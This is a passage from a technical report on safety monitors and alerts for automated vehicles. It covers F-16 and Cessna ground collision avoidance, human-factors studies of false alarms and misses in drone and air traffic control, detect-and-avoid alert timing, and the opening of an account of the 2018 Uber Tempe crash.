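| 10° | 25 m | 65 m | 90 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 190 m | 400 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 325 m | 1,075 m |

A monitor that acts at a fixed 400 m would be about right for the 30° dive. In the 10° dive it would act about seven seconds before the aircraft reached the 90 m in the last column, and in the 60° dive it would act 350 m too low to save the aircraft. Even so, the F-22 programme adopted the automatic pull-up with a preset altitude instead of the terrain map, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-22's system is therefore simpler, and its results are weak evidence about the F-16's.

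### Six warning systems and an unchanged accident rate

Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force had put six different warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot. They also often came too early, which annoyed pilots, and some ignored the systems or switched them off. Niedober and colleagues add that a pilot in a hard manoeuvre may misread the warning or fly the escape badly.

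Warnings also have a timing problem. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice a warning, understand it and start to pull up, the warning must come at least two seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would work. In flight tests, pilots considered an automatic recovery too early if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before that moment. If they judge warnings by the same standard, every warning early enough to be useful will be a nuisance. (The two seconds are an assumption, and pilots may well tolerate an early light or tone better than an early takeover of the controls.) An automatic recovery avoids the problem because the computer needs almost no time to react.

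The unchanged accident rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that the warnings had no effect. F-16 missions may have become more dangerous over the same years, with the warnings offsetting the added risk. Niedober and colleagues credit terrain warnings with significantly reducing these accidents in aviation more widely, but airline crews usually fly more gently and have longer to respond than F-16 pilots.

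Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016) reports that the Air Force halted work on a functioning Auto GCAS in the 1990s because of data on how often disoriented pilots flew into terrain. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind that decision and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. He obtained those hours and rechecked the accident reports. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Air Combat Command reports his estimate that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in aircraft.

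### The 1.5-second budget

To find out how late a recovery had to be, test pilots flew towards the ground at different dive and bank angles and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that engineers could tell whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues date this work to 1997, by which time Sweden had joined the programme.

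The engineers concluded that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is aggressive, meaning that it uses much of the aircraft's available manoeuvring power, and timely. A timely recovery begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still miss the ground. The engineers call this 1.5-second interval the nuisance budget.

The two conditions depend on each other because a gentler recovery has to start sooner, as with Guardrails. In the 30° dive above, a 2 g pull-out would have to begin nearly five seconds earlier than a 5 g one, and few pilots would tolerate that.

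The budget also limits how much uncertainty the designers can allow for. The terrain map, the navigation data and the recovery model all contain errors, and each allowance makes the system act earlier. If the allowances total more than 1.5 seconds, the designers have to improve the map or the sensors, or accept some crashes.

Accounts differ on when the recovery begins. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) gives 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Burns said her team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. The figures are compatible if 1.5 seconds is the earliest the recovery is allowed to start and it usually starts later.

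### Why nuisance ranks above collision

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three design principles of Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, written for developers of similar systems for light aircraft, explains that under this order the system acts only when both the danger and the safety benefit of acting are certain.

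The case for ranking nuisance so high is that pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98 of every 100 ground collisions and pilots always leave it on. Another starts its recoveries several seconds earlier and would prevent all 100 if left on, but pilots switch it off for one flight in ten. If collisions are spread evenly over flights, the second version prevents only 90. To prevent more collisions than the first, it must be on for more than 98% of the flights that would otherwise end in one. Pilots are most likely to switch it off for low flying, where both the early activations and the collisions happen, so it could fail to prevent more than one collision in ten.

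These numbers are invented, except the 98%. Auto GCAS was meant to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind, which implies that its designers accepted that it could not prevent a few. The history of the six warning systems supports the assumption that pilots disable a system that annoys them, but we can't tell from it how many would disable an automatic one, or how early it would have to intervene for them to do so.

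Waiting longer to start a recovery also leaves less margin for error. In the 30° dive, the aircraft loses 100 m of height in 0.8 seconds and only about 30 m in 0.25 seconds. If a recovery begins with 0.25 seconds to spare and the aircraft is 40 m lower than the system calculates, it hits the ground, unless the prediction already allowed for an error of that size. For an F-16, waiting usually adds little risk, because the aircraft can pull out so sharply that a late recovery still works. For an aircraft with a weaker pull-up, avoiding early recoveries much more often means missing necessary ones.

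Doing no harm is easier to defend as the top priority because an unneeded 5 g pull-up can itself cause an accident. Burns pointed out that the pull-up could put the aircraft on a collision course with another. Her laboratory was therefore combining Auto GCAS with a second system, which avoids other aircraft by choosing among nine manoeuvres, including one that pushes the nose down.

Unlike a pilot, a learned controller will not switch off its monitor because of unwanted activations, so a designer could let the monitor act sooner. The remaining reasons to wait are that an unneeded recovery can cause harm or disrupt the mission, and that the operator can still disable the monitor if it keeps disrupting flights.

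### Counting the saves

The latest official count dates from July 2021, when the Air Force Research Laboratory credited Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 F-16s, the last of them in July 2020. There was one more pilot than aircraft because one F-16 was a two-seater, as Asia Times explained when the total was one lower. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, claims 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its undated page *Auto GCAS*. In May 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that the Air Force was expanding and upgrading the system, but gave no new total.

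Some saves are easy to confirm. Airman describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, watching from another F-16, called for him to recover and got no response. The student's aircraft then rolled upright and pulled up. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had done it. After the flight, they confirmed from a recording of the cockpit display that it was the system.

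The first save, in November 2014, is harder to judge. The pilot was diving steeply in a practice strafing attack when the system intervened. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he joined the recovery, pulled 7 g and levelled out 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. The same article also gives the recovery height as just over 500 feet. He was clearly able to pull hard, but he probably would not have done so in time without the system, since it acts so late. That depends on what he had noticed.

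The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports three activations on the F-22 between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considers one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves. If Lockheed Martin is right that the other two are uncertain, one or both may have been unnecessary.

Air Combat Command reports no failures in 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights. The FAA VAIL Project states that no F-16 had an accident of the kind the system is meant to prevent in the more than eight years after the Air Force installed it. That claim comes from a project that promotes the same technology, and it depends on how investigators classify each crash. If an F-16 hits the ground after its pilot blacks out, for example, they could record the crash as a loss of control.

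Crashes of aircraft without Auto GCAS can also be wrongly counted against it. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system did not work, based on a crashed aircraft that had never carried it. A Taiwanese F-16V that disappeared at night in January 2026 also lacked the system. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, installation on older F-16s requires new wiring, structural work and a special computer because their flight controls are analogue. The pilot of the missing aircraft had reported a fault that hid his flight path and altitude, then radioed that he was ejecting. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have helped.

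The official accounts give the number of saves, but not how often the system pulled up when the pilot was about to do so anyway or when there was no danger. The rate of nuisance activations in service is therefore unknown. The best evidence that it is low is pilot testimony.

### What pilots said about it

Koltai and colleagues conducted the most careful interviews, before the system entered service. They questioned 15 test pilots who had all flown with Auto GCAS, half of whom had worked with it for at least two and a half years. Lyons and colleagues, reporting on the same project, found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to pilots' trust. Pilots said the system never acted sooner than they would have. They also liked its reliability in tests and its use of the same wings-level 5 g pull they had learned in training.

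Eleven of the pilots graphed their trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most had trusted it too little at first. With experience, their trust rose to slightly below the level they thought it deserved. Koltai and colleagues describe this as healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn as part of their job.

Although pilots prize control of their aircraft, about two thirds said they would accept automation at level 7 on a ten-point scale. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. But several pilots thought the system would be good for their colleagues and that they did not need it themselves, so they had little reason to leave it on.

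Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Three of the 15 said having it would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. If many pilots did the same, the number of saves would rise without flying becoming safer, because some saves would come from dives that pilots would otherwise have avoided.

This worry lay behind a dispute about the cockpit display. As a collision approaches, two chevrons (arrowheads) appear at the sides of the pilot's view, and they meet when the automatic recovery is due. Supporters said the chevrons let pilots pull up before the system does. Opponents feared pilots would use them to judge how low they could go. Pilots who test new designs mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test whether a system is ready for service mostly wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest having some pilots fly a simulator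 with chevrons and others without, to see which group flies lower.

The fifteen people interviewed had helped to develop the system, so they were likely to think well of it, as Koltai and colleagues acknowledge. The research team also had working ties with the organisations that ran the programme. Koltai and colleagues called for a field study of ordinary F-16 pilots. Much less formally, a writer for the military aviation site Fighter Sweep interviewed a number of current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. That fits a low rate of nuisance activations, although pilots may be reluctant to criticise a system that has saved their friends.

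### The same idea in a Cessna

Light aircraft have far more fatal accidents than airliners, and researchers estimate that automatic ground collision avoidance could save about 110 lives a year in the United States. NASA has built a version as part of a runtime assurance system for autonomous aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture*, tested it for the Federal Aviation Administration with settings for a Cessna 172. They measured both protection against collisions and unwanted activations, which cannot both be measured from the public record of the F-16. Neither test involved a learned controller.

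A Cessna cannot clear a ridge with a 5 g pull-up, but it is slow enough to turn away from one. The system therefore predicts three recoveries: a climb straight ahead and climbing turns to the left and right. It waits until only one of them would still clear the terrain by at least 50 feet, then flies that recovery just before it would also fail to do so.

| | Protection test | Nuisance test |
| --- | --- | --- |
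| Flights | 64,493 simulated scenarios | 8,241 recorded flight segments, 3,377 hours in all |
| Place | Flat and mountainous parts of southern California | Around Van Nuys airport, Los Angeles, January to April 2021 |
| What the aircraft was doing | An autopilot flew it towards the ground | Ordinary flying, with no ground collisions |
| Activations | 49,804 | 6,757 |
| Result | No crash after 98.45% of activations | One or more activations in 34.05% of segments |

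The protection rate is a share of activations, not of all scenarios. The system did not activate in the remaining 14,700 or so. The researchers also excluded any scenario in which it would have activated at the very start, because they considered the aircraft already in danger. This exclusion is fair to the system, but it removes some of the hardest cases.

Many of the 771 crashes happened near stalling speed or in steep mountains, where a light aircraft may have no good escape route. Left turns protected the aircraft in 96.6% of cases and right turns in 98.8%. Separate tests had found that the software predicted left turns less accurately, so better tuning might narrow that gap.

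The researchers tested for nuisance activations by replaying recorded flights through the software. Aircraft broadcast their position, height and speed about once a second, and the team used these to calculate missing quantities such as bank angle. An activation was any moment when the software would have commanded a recovery. The recorded aircraft could not respond, so one low circuit of an airfield could produce several activations, whereas a real recovery would have interrupted the flight. The share of segments with an activation is therefore a better guide than the total, which works out at two activations an hour.

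None of these aircraft hit the ground, so by the strict definition every activation was a false alarm. But Hook and colleagues judged a few warranted, for example when a pilot practised emergency landings away from any runway. Others came from bad data, including a recorded altitude that dropped almost to zero within seconds. Bad data affected less than 1% of the flights, so it cannot explain much of the 34%.

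Most activations happened near runways, especially in touch-and-go practice, when a pilot lands and takes off again without stopping. The software already ignored danger inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this cut the share of segments with an activation from 60% to 34%. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, as the aircraft descended to line up with the runway. An unexpected climbing turn at that point could endanger the aircraft.

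### How one system can produce both figures

The 98.45% was measured on flights heading for the ground, and the 34% on flights that were not. A system that pulled up constantly would do well on the first measure and very badly on the second. Since real flights rarely head for the ground, the second measure matters far more to a pilot's experience. If one flight in 100,000 would end in a ground collision (an assumed figure) and the rest resembled those around Van Nuys, the system would interrupt about 34,000 safe flights for every flight it saved.

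Both figures also result from the system acting early. In most simulated recoveries, the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the required 50 feet. Tests of the prediction software had shown that the aircraft tended to fly higher than predicted. The terrain map's compression method also raises each tile above the ground it covers, typically by about 15 feet in this region. Each error adds a little protection and makes the system act a little sooner.

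In open country, the pilot would hardly notice the 50-foot buffer and the 15-foot allowance for map error. On a standard 3° approach, however, an aircraft 500 m from the runway is only about 86 feet up, so these margins leave about 21 feet for the height it would lose before it began to climb. If the software predicts a greater loss in all three recoveries, it commands one of them, even though the pilot is landing normally.

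Hook and colleagues conclude that the system tends towards high protection and frequent nuisance activations, and suggest giving up some protection to reduce them. The VAIL project's account of such systems puts avoiding nuisance activations ahead of preventing collisions, as the F-16's designers did, but that ranking does not determine when the software acts. The F-16 team set the timing by measuring how late pilots wanted a recovery to be and holding the software to it. A similar delay would probably reduce the Cessna's protection only slightly over flat ground, where most recoveries had height to spare. It would reduce protection more at low speed in the mountains, where the crashes are already concentrated.

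The researchers also propose ignoring danger within a set distance of the nearest runway, instead of using the narrow rectangles. This should prevent many of the activations during landing practice. It would not prevent activations at unrecorded airstrips, and the system would not protect an aircraft that descended into a hillside within that distance.

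## How drone operators respond to imperfect alarms

A pilot who dislikes unneeded pull-ups can switch off Auto GCAS. A drone operator with a poor alarm may instead leave it on and respond more slowly, which is harder to notice. If the alarm misses real problems, the operator may go back to watching the instruments and have less attention for other work.

Researchers at the University of Illinois measured both effects in simulated drone flights. A human flew the drone, and the alarm monitored its onboard systems rather than a learned controller's actions. But the operator of a learned controller would similarly have other work to do and an alarm that is sometimes wrong.

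### An alarm on the system gauges

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave 39 student pilots three jobs at once. The pilots flew to set coordinates and answered a question about what the camera showed there, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched for small camouflaged targets. They also had to report system failures shown on a set of gauges. Each pilot faced ten failures over the experiment and had 30 seconds to report each one.

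One group had no alarm, and a second had an audible alarm that was never wrong. The other two groups had alarms that were 60% reliable. One group's alarm made three false alarms and one miss, and the other's made three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told these two groups which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

When pilots were not busy, every group found every failure, and all three alarms made pilots faster. The alarms' errors mattered when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

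| Alarm | Failures detected when busy | Average response time | Alarm to first look at the gauges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | — |
| Never wrong | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s |

The alarm in the third row sounded for nearly every failure, but busy pilots who had it found fewer than half of the failures, while pilots with no alarm found almost all of them. The false-alarm group took 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges than the group whose alarm was never wrong, and about seven seconds longer to check them before responding.

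Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked immediately when it did sound, but they watched the gauges more while it was silent. An eye tracker showed that they spent 19% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no alarm and 6% for those with a perfect one. They also found only 61% of the camouflaged targets, compared with 89% for pilots with no alarm, although the differences between groups on this task were only marginally significant.

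These percentages are rough, because each group had about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot. But the pattern agrees with two earlier drone experiments that Dixon and Wickens report in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*.

### Compliance and reliance

Wickens and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction Joachim Meyer drew in 2001 between compliance and reliance. Operators comply with an alarm when they drop other work to respond to it, and rely on it when they do not check the gauges while it is silent. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

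A perfectly rational operator would judge separately how far to trust an alarm when it sounds and when it is silent. If an alarm often sounds for nothing but never misses a failure, the operator can trust its silence completely and has no reason to check the gauges between alarms. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way. Their 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The experiment did not involve a drone. Half of the 80 scored trials contained a failure. The two imperfect alarms were each right on 48 trials, or 60%, but one was prone to false alarms and the other to missed failures.

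| | Alarm with false alarms only | Alarm with misses only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials on which it sounded | 72, of which 40 correctly | 8, all correctly |
| Trials on which it stayed silent | 8, all correctly | 72, of which 40 correctly |
| Response time after a correct alarm | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 243 | 182 |

Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to report a failure, so the false-alarm group would have responded faster without its alarm. That group also tracked worse than the group with no alarm, even when its alarm was silent and it could safely have ignored the gauge. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance. Misses damaged only reliance, since the group whose alarm missed failures responded to its rare alarms as fast as students with a perfect alarm.

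Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, frequent alarms may distract people from tracking. Second, false alarms may lead people to distrust the whole system because they are more obvious than misses, which may go unnoticed for some time. Third, people may look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. The experiment could not separate these explanations, but distraction seems likely when an alarm sounds on nine trials in ten. The second explanation would fit the F-16 test pilots, whose trust in Auto GCAS depended most on the absence of false alarms.

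Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. They measured how well people did the two tasks, which doesn't account for how serious an accident would be. A missed failure in the experiment meant a student lost one trial, but it could destroy an aircraft if the operator is the only backup. That is a good reason for designers to accept some false alarms.

### When an alarm is worse than none

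Dixon and Wickens later pooled the research to estimate how reliable an alarm must be before people do better with it than without it. Their answer, published in 2007, was about 70%. Reliability here means

(correct alarms + correct silences) / all events.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain the 2007 analysis in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The analysis took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each from −2 to 2, based on whether the automated aid made performance significantly worse or better. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

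Scoring by significance throws away information, because a large effect in a small study may count as nothing. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the size of each effect, measured in standard deviations. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they found

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which is zero at about 65%. The confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

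The evidence that an alarm can be worse than none is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not cross from benefit to harm. All nine harmful results in the table come from people who were doing several tasks and whose main task was not the aided one. The aid helped in every comparison where people had only one task. The threshold may therefore apply to busy operators and not to people with time to check each alarm.

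A single reliability percentage also does not distinguish false alarms from misses. At 60% reliability, the formula predicts a harm of about 0.4 standard deviations. The results for Dixon and colleagues' two alarms ranged from a harm of 2.4 standard deviations with false alarms to a benefit of about 0.4 with misses.

The most serious problem for an action monitor is how to count correct silences, the checks on which it rightly gives no alert. The hypothetical monitor in the base-rate example was right on 99.9% of its checks, far above any proposed threshold, although nine in ten of its alerts were false. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. The probe passed their 65% threshold when they counted every correct silence and failed when they counted none.

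The share of alerts that are correct doesn't provide a better threshold either. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between that share and the benefit to the operator. In one visual search study in their table, people did much better with alerts even though only 23% of them were correct. But in the driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings.

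The 70% figure is best read as a warning that a busy operator may do better with no alarm than with a bad one, and reaching 70% does not make an alarm good enough.

### Controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Air traffic controllers get many false alarms, so they should be badly affected if false alarms cause people to ignore true ones. Their radar software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will pass too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 real-world alerts and found that 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% at different centres.

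At centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers at those centres left true alerts unanswered or responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The researchers concluded that the alert software did not need substantial changes.

The frequency of false alarms cannot explain why the student pilots did so much worse. At most about a third of the alarms in their false-alarm condition were false, a smaller share than the average for the controllers.

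A more likely reason is that controllers' main job is to watch the aircraft the alerts are about, so when an alert sounds, they often already know whether the conflict is real. The student pilots monitored the gauges as a side task and had to interrupt a camera inspection to check an alarm. Controllers are also experienced professionals, while the student pilots had only one practice leg.

The study of air traffic controllers supports the first explanation. When the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system's silence and complied less with its alerts. The operator of a learned controller may have the same difficulty much of the time, because a neural network's next manoeuvre may be hard to foresee, whereas a human pilot usually has a plan that others can follow.

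Records from real operations also have weaknesses, because false-alarm rates were not randomly assigned to the centres and a controller's response can change whether a conflict happens. Other field data are less reassuring. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 45%.

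*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that most alerts got no response and that many were very brief. A controller who does nothing may have ignored the alert or may have already solved the problem.

### From alert to command

A remote pilot has no cockpit window through which to see other aircraft. Detect-and-avoid systems show nearby traffic on a screen and raise an alert when they predict that the drone will come too close to another aircraft, which engineers call losing "well clear". NASA has used simulations to measure how quickly pilots respond to these alerts.

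Fern (2016) summarises the results in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*. A yellow corrective alert meant that the drone would lose well clear in 25 to 75 seconds, so the pilot had time to coordinate with air traffic control. A red warning alert meant that fewer than 25 seconds remained and the pilot should manoeuvre immediately. The table gives the range of average times across four display designs.

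| Stage | Corrective alert | Warning alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert to first input | 10–21 s | 4–5 s |
| Entering and sending the command | 6–10 s | 4–6 s |
| Total | 18–27 s | 8–10 s |

Pilots responded more slowly to corrective alerts because they had other useful things to do first. They were slowest, on average, with a display that let them test a manoeuvre before sending it. They skipped such steps when an alert was red.

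Drone pilots can respond faster when the system also chooses the manoeuvre. In *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, Rorie (2018) reports that drone pilots responded to corrective collision-avoidance advisories within the five seconds required of pilots on board.

These times are probably close to the best operators can do. In one NASA experiment described below, pilots faced 15 conflicts in each 45-minute scenario, and every one would have ended in a loss of well clear if they had done nothing, so they had good reason to expect alerts and believe them. An operator halfway through an uneventful shift, or one who has just dealt with several false alarms, would probably take longer. In Wickens and colleagues' study, the group whose alarm gave false alarms took more than 18 seconds longer than the group with a perfect alarm.

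The average response time is also too short to use as a limit, since many responses take longer. In the same NASA experiment, the fastest group took 8.1 seconds on average to respond to urgent alerts. The published error on that average implies a standard deviation of about three seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one response in 20 would take 13 seconds or more.

A vehicle can leave its safe set much faster than that. At a height of 31 m, the descending vehicle from the first section is a twentieth of a second from leaving its safe set, even with an automatic backup. Each extra second of delay adds 20 m to the height it needs, so an alert to a human would have to come much earlier.

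| Who responds | Delay | Lowest height for the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic backup | 0.5 s | 30 m |
| Pilot following a specific instruction | 5 s | 120 m |
| Pilot responding to a warning | 8 s | 180 m |
| Slow response to a warning | 13 s | 280 m |
| Pilot responding to a corrective alert | 18–27 s | 380–560 m |

(This calculation ignores delays in the radio link and treats the pilot's command as full braking.)

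An alert early enough for a human to act on will often be unnecessary, as with the F-16's old ground warnings. The geofenced drone described earlier needs 56 m to stop from 15 m/s, so if an operator takes eight seconds to respond, the alert has to come about 176 m from the fence. On a site 350 m wide, every straight crossing at that speed would set off the alert about halfway across, even if the controller always turned in time, so the operator would soon have many reasons to doubt the alerts.

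### Graded alerts, suggested manoeuvres and likelihoods

Fern compared simulations that differed in several ways, so the red alert may not have caused all the improvement. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) tested the red alert's effect more directly. Fifteen experienced pilots, split into three groups, flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. One group had only the yellow alert, another also heard "Maneuver Now" when the situation became urgent, and the third got the yellow alert, the voice and a red symbol. The table covers conflicts that began 15 or 25 seconds before the loss of well clear.

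| Urgent alert | Average time to send a command | Contacted air traffic control first | Lost well clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (yellow only) | 12.6 s | 76% | 47% |
| Voice | 8.9 s | 42% | 41% |
| Voice and red symbol | 8.1 s | 12% | 16% |

The red symbol saved less than a second compared with the voice alone, but with it far fewer pilots spent their remaining time talking to a controller. Such calls caused 60 of the 79 losses that the researchers attributed to pilots. Pilots said they could miss a change in the spoken alert while talking or doing another task, partly because every spoken alert began with "Traffic".

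Each group had only five pilots, so individual habits affected the results. Two pilots in the voice-only group made most of that group's ineffective manoeuvres because they changed altitude first, whatever the distance. The aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, so it needs 27 seconds to gain the required 450 feet of vertical separation, which is too long when only 15 or 25 seconds remain.

When pilots had more than 25 seconds, the three groups did about equally well, with one loss each, so a mild alert was enough. *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, an FAA experiment, reports preliminary results suggesting that the lowest grade can be milder still. Reducing it from a caution to an advisory did not change how fast pilots manoeuvred or how often they lost well clear, although they were less likely to notice the traffic before a stronger alert.

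A display can also save time by preparing the pilot's response. In one of the simulations that Fern describes, two displays calculated a single manoeuvre and loaded it into the controls. Pilots needed 2 to 3 seconds to enter and send a command on these displays, compared with 8 to 9 on the other two. A pilot who only has to press "send" may check the suggestion less carefully, which these times do not measure. Designers have not settled how much a display should suggest. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) had remote pilots evaluate both guidance that marks bands of directions and climb rates to avoid and guidance that proposes a route.

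A monitor can also show how likely its alarm is to be right, which is meant to help operators act quickly on strong alerts and check weak ones, but people use such information poorly. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with a fairly accurate aid that gave its own judgement and an estimate of certainty. They underused it so much that their results approached those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people combined their judgements far more efficiently. This is a reason for caution about displays such as the breach probability that Yoon and colleagues' geofence monitor can report, because an operator may see the number rise and still not know when to act.

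An alert could also show why it was triggered, for example by displaying the sensor reading beside the limit. In the drone experiment, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system spent about seven seconds checking the gauges once they looked at them, and showing the reason might shorten that check. Wickens and colleagues did not test this. The explanation would help only if the operator could verify it independently, because a faulty sensor would produce a convincing explanation for a false alarm.

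### One operator, several drones

Alarms matter more when one person supervises several vehicles, because nobody can watch all the instruments at once. Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms caused much the same disruption in a 2005 simulation with two or four drones as in the single-drone experiments. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) studied 131 people in a simulation of multi-drone surveillance, varying the automation's reliability and measuring changes over time. Wohleber points out that these operators keep switching between tasks, unlike people in the usual laboratory test of vigilance, who wait for one kind of signal.

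Alerts from different drones can also overlap. If each of five drones raised alerts as often as in Monk and colleagues' scenarios, the operator would get one every 36 seconds on average. A corrective alert takes about 23 seconds to handle. If the alerts were independent, the chance that another drone would raise one in that time would be about 40%. If each drone raised alerts a tenth as often, the chance would be about 5%.

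Alerts on a fleet may not be independent, however. Drones that run copies of the same learned controller could all respond badly to the same gust, so the operator would get several alerts at once, when each was most likely to be real. An alert system for a fleet therefore has to rank alerts by how much time is left to respond, and the monitors have to protect the drones still waiting for the operator.

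Distrust of a badly tuned alarm may also spread to a good one and weaken the response to it. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The data suggest that people judged each aid partly by the other's record.

### Which decisions can wait

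Whether the operator or the monitor should decide depends on the time left until the last moment when a recovery would still work, which comes before the collision itself. If that time is shorter than a slow human response, the monitor has to act without asking permission. By NASA's figures, this applies to anything that leaves less than about 13 seconds, such as pulling up above terrain, making the last turn before a geofence, or keeping load factor within limits. The operator still needs to know afterwards what the monitor did.

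With about 13 to 30 seconds left, an operator can often respond, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. The monitor can raise an urgent alert showing the required action, then intervene at the last safe moment if the operator has not sent an adequate command. The operator can then choose a manoeuvre that suits the mission better, and one who responds too slowly loses only that choice. A false alert also does less harm than an unnecessary automatic manoeuvre, as long as false alerts are rare enough that the operator keeps responding.

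Decisions that can wait more than half a minute can usually be left to a human, and many of them need one. Examples are rerouting around airspace that has just closed, choosing a landing site, responding to a failed model check early in the flight, and deciding whether to continue after the monitor has intervened repeatedly. These boundaries are rough because they come from experienced pilots who each flew one simulated aircraft, and an operator with five drones would need more time.

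An automatic backup also lets the designer set separate thresholds for the alert and the backup. The backup can enforce the limit even if the alert comes late or not at all, so the alert can have a stricter threshold and produce fewer false alarms. Where the human is the only backup, as in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, holding back an alert to avoid a false alarm leaves that person less time to respond.

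## The 2018 Uber test-car collision: an alert too late to act on

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The case is relevant here because the driving system restricted its own braking and relied on a human driver for anything more. However, the software that planned the car's movements was not a reinforcement-learning controller, and its limits were part of the driving system, not a separate monitor.

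The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from video of the road and the driver. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. One test driver sat at the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

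### A cap, a delay and an alert

Uber's system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), although police tests found that the car could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. It could also increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² every second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. If preventing a collision required harder or more sudden braking than this, the system treated the situation as an emergency and followed these steps:

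1. It held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The driver received no alert and could take over at any time.
2. If the hazard remained after the second and capped braking could prevent a collision, the system braked as hard as the cap allowed.
3. If capped braking could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake up to the cap just to make the impact less severe.

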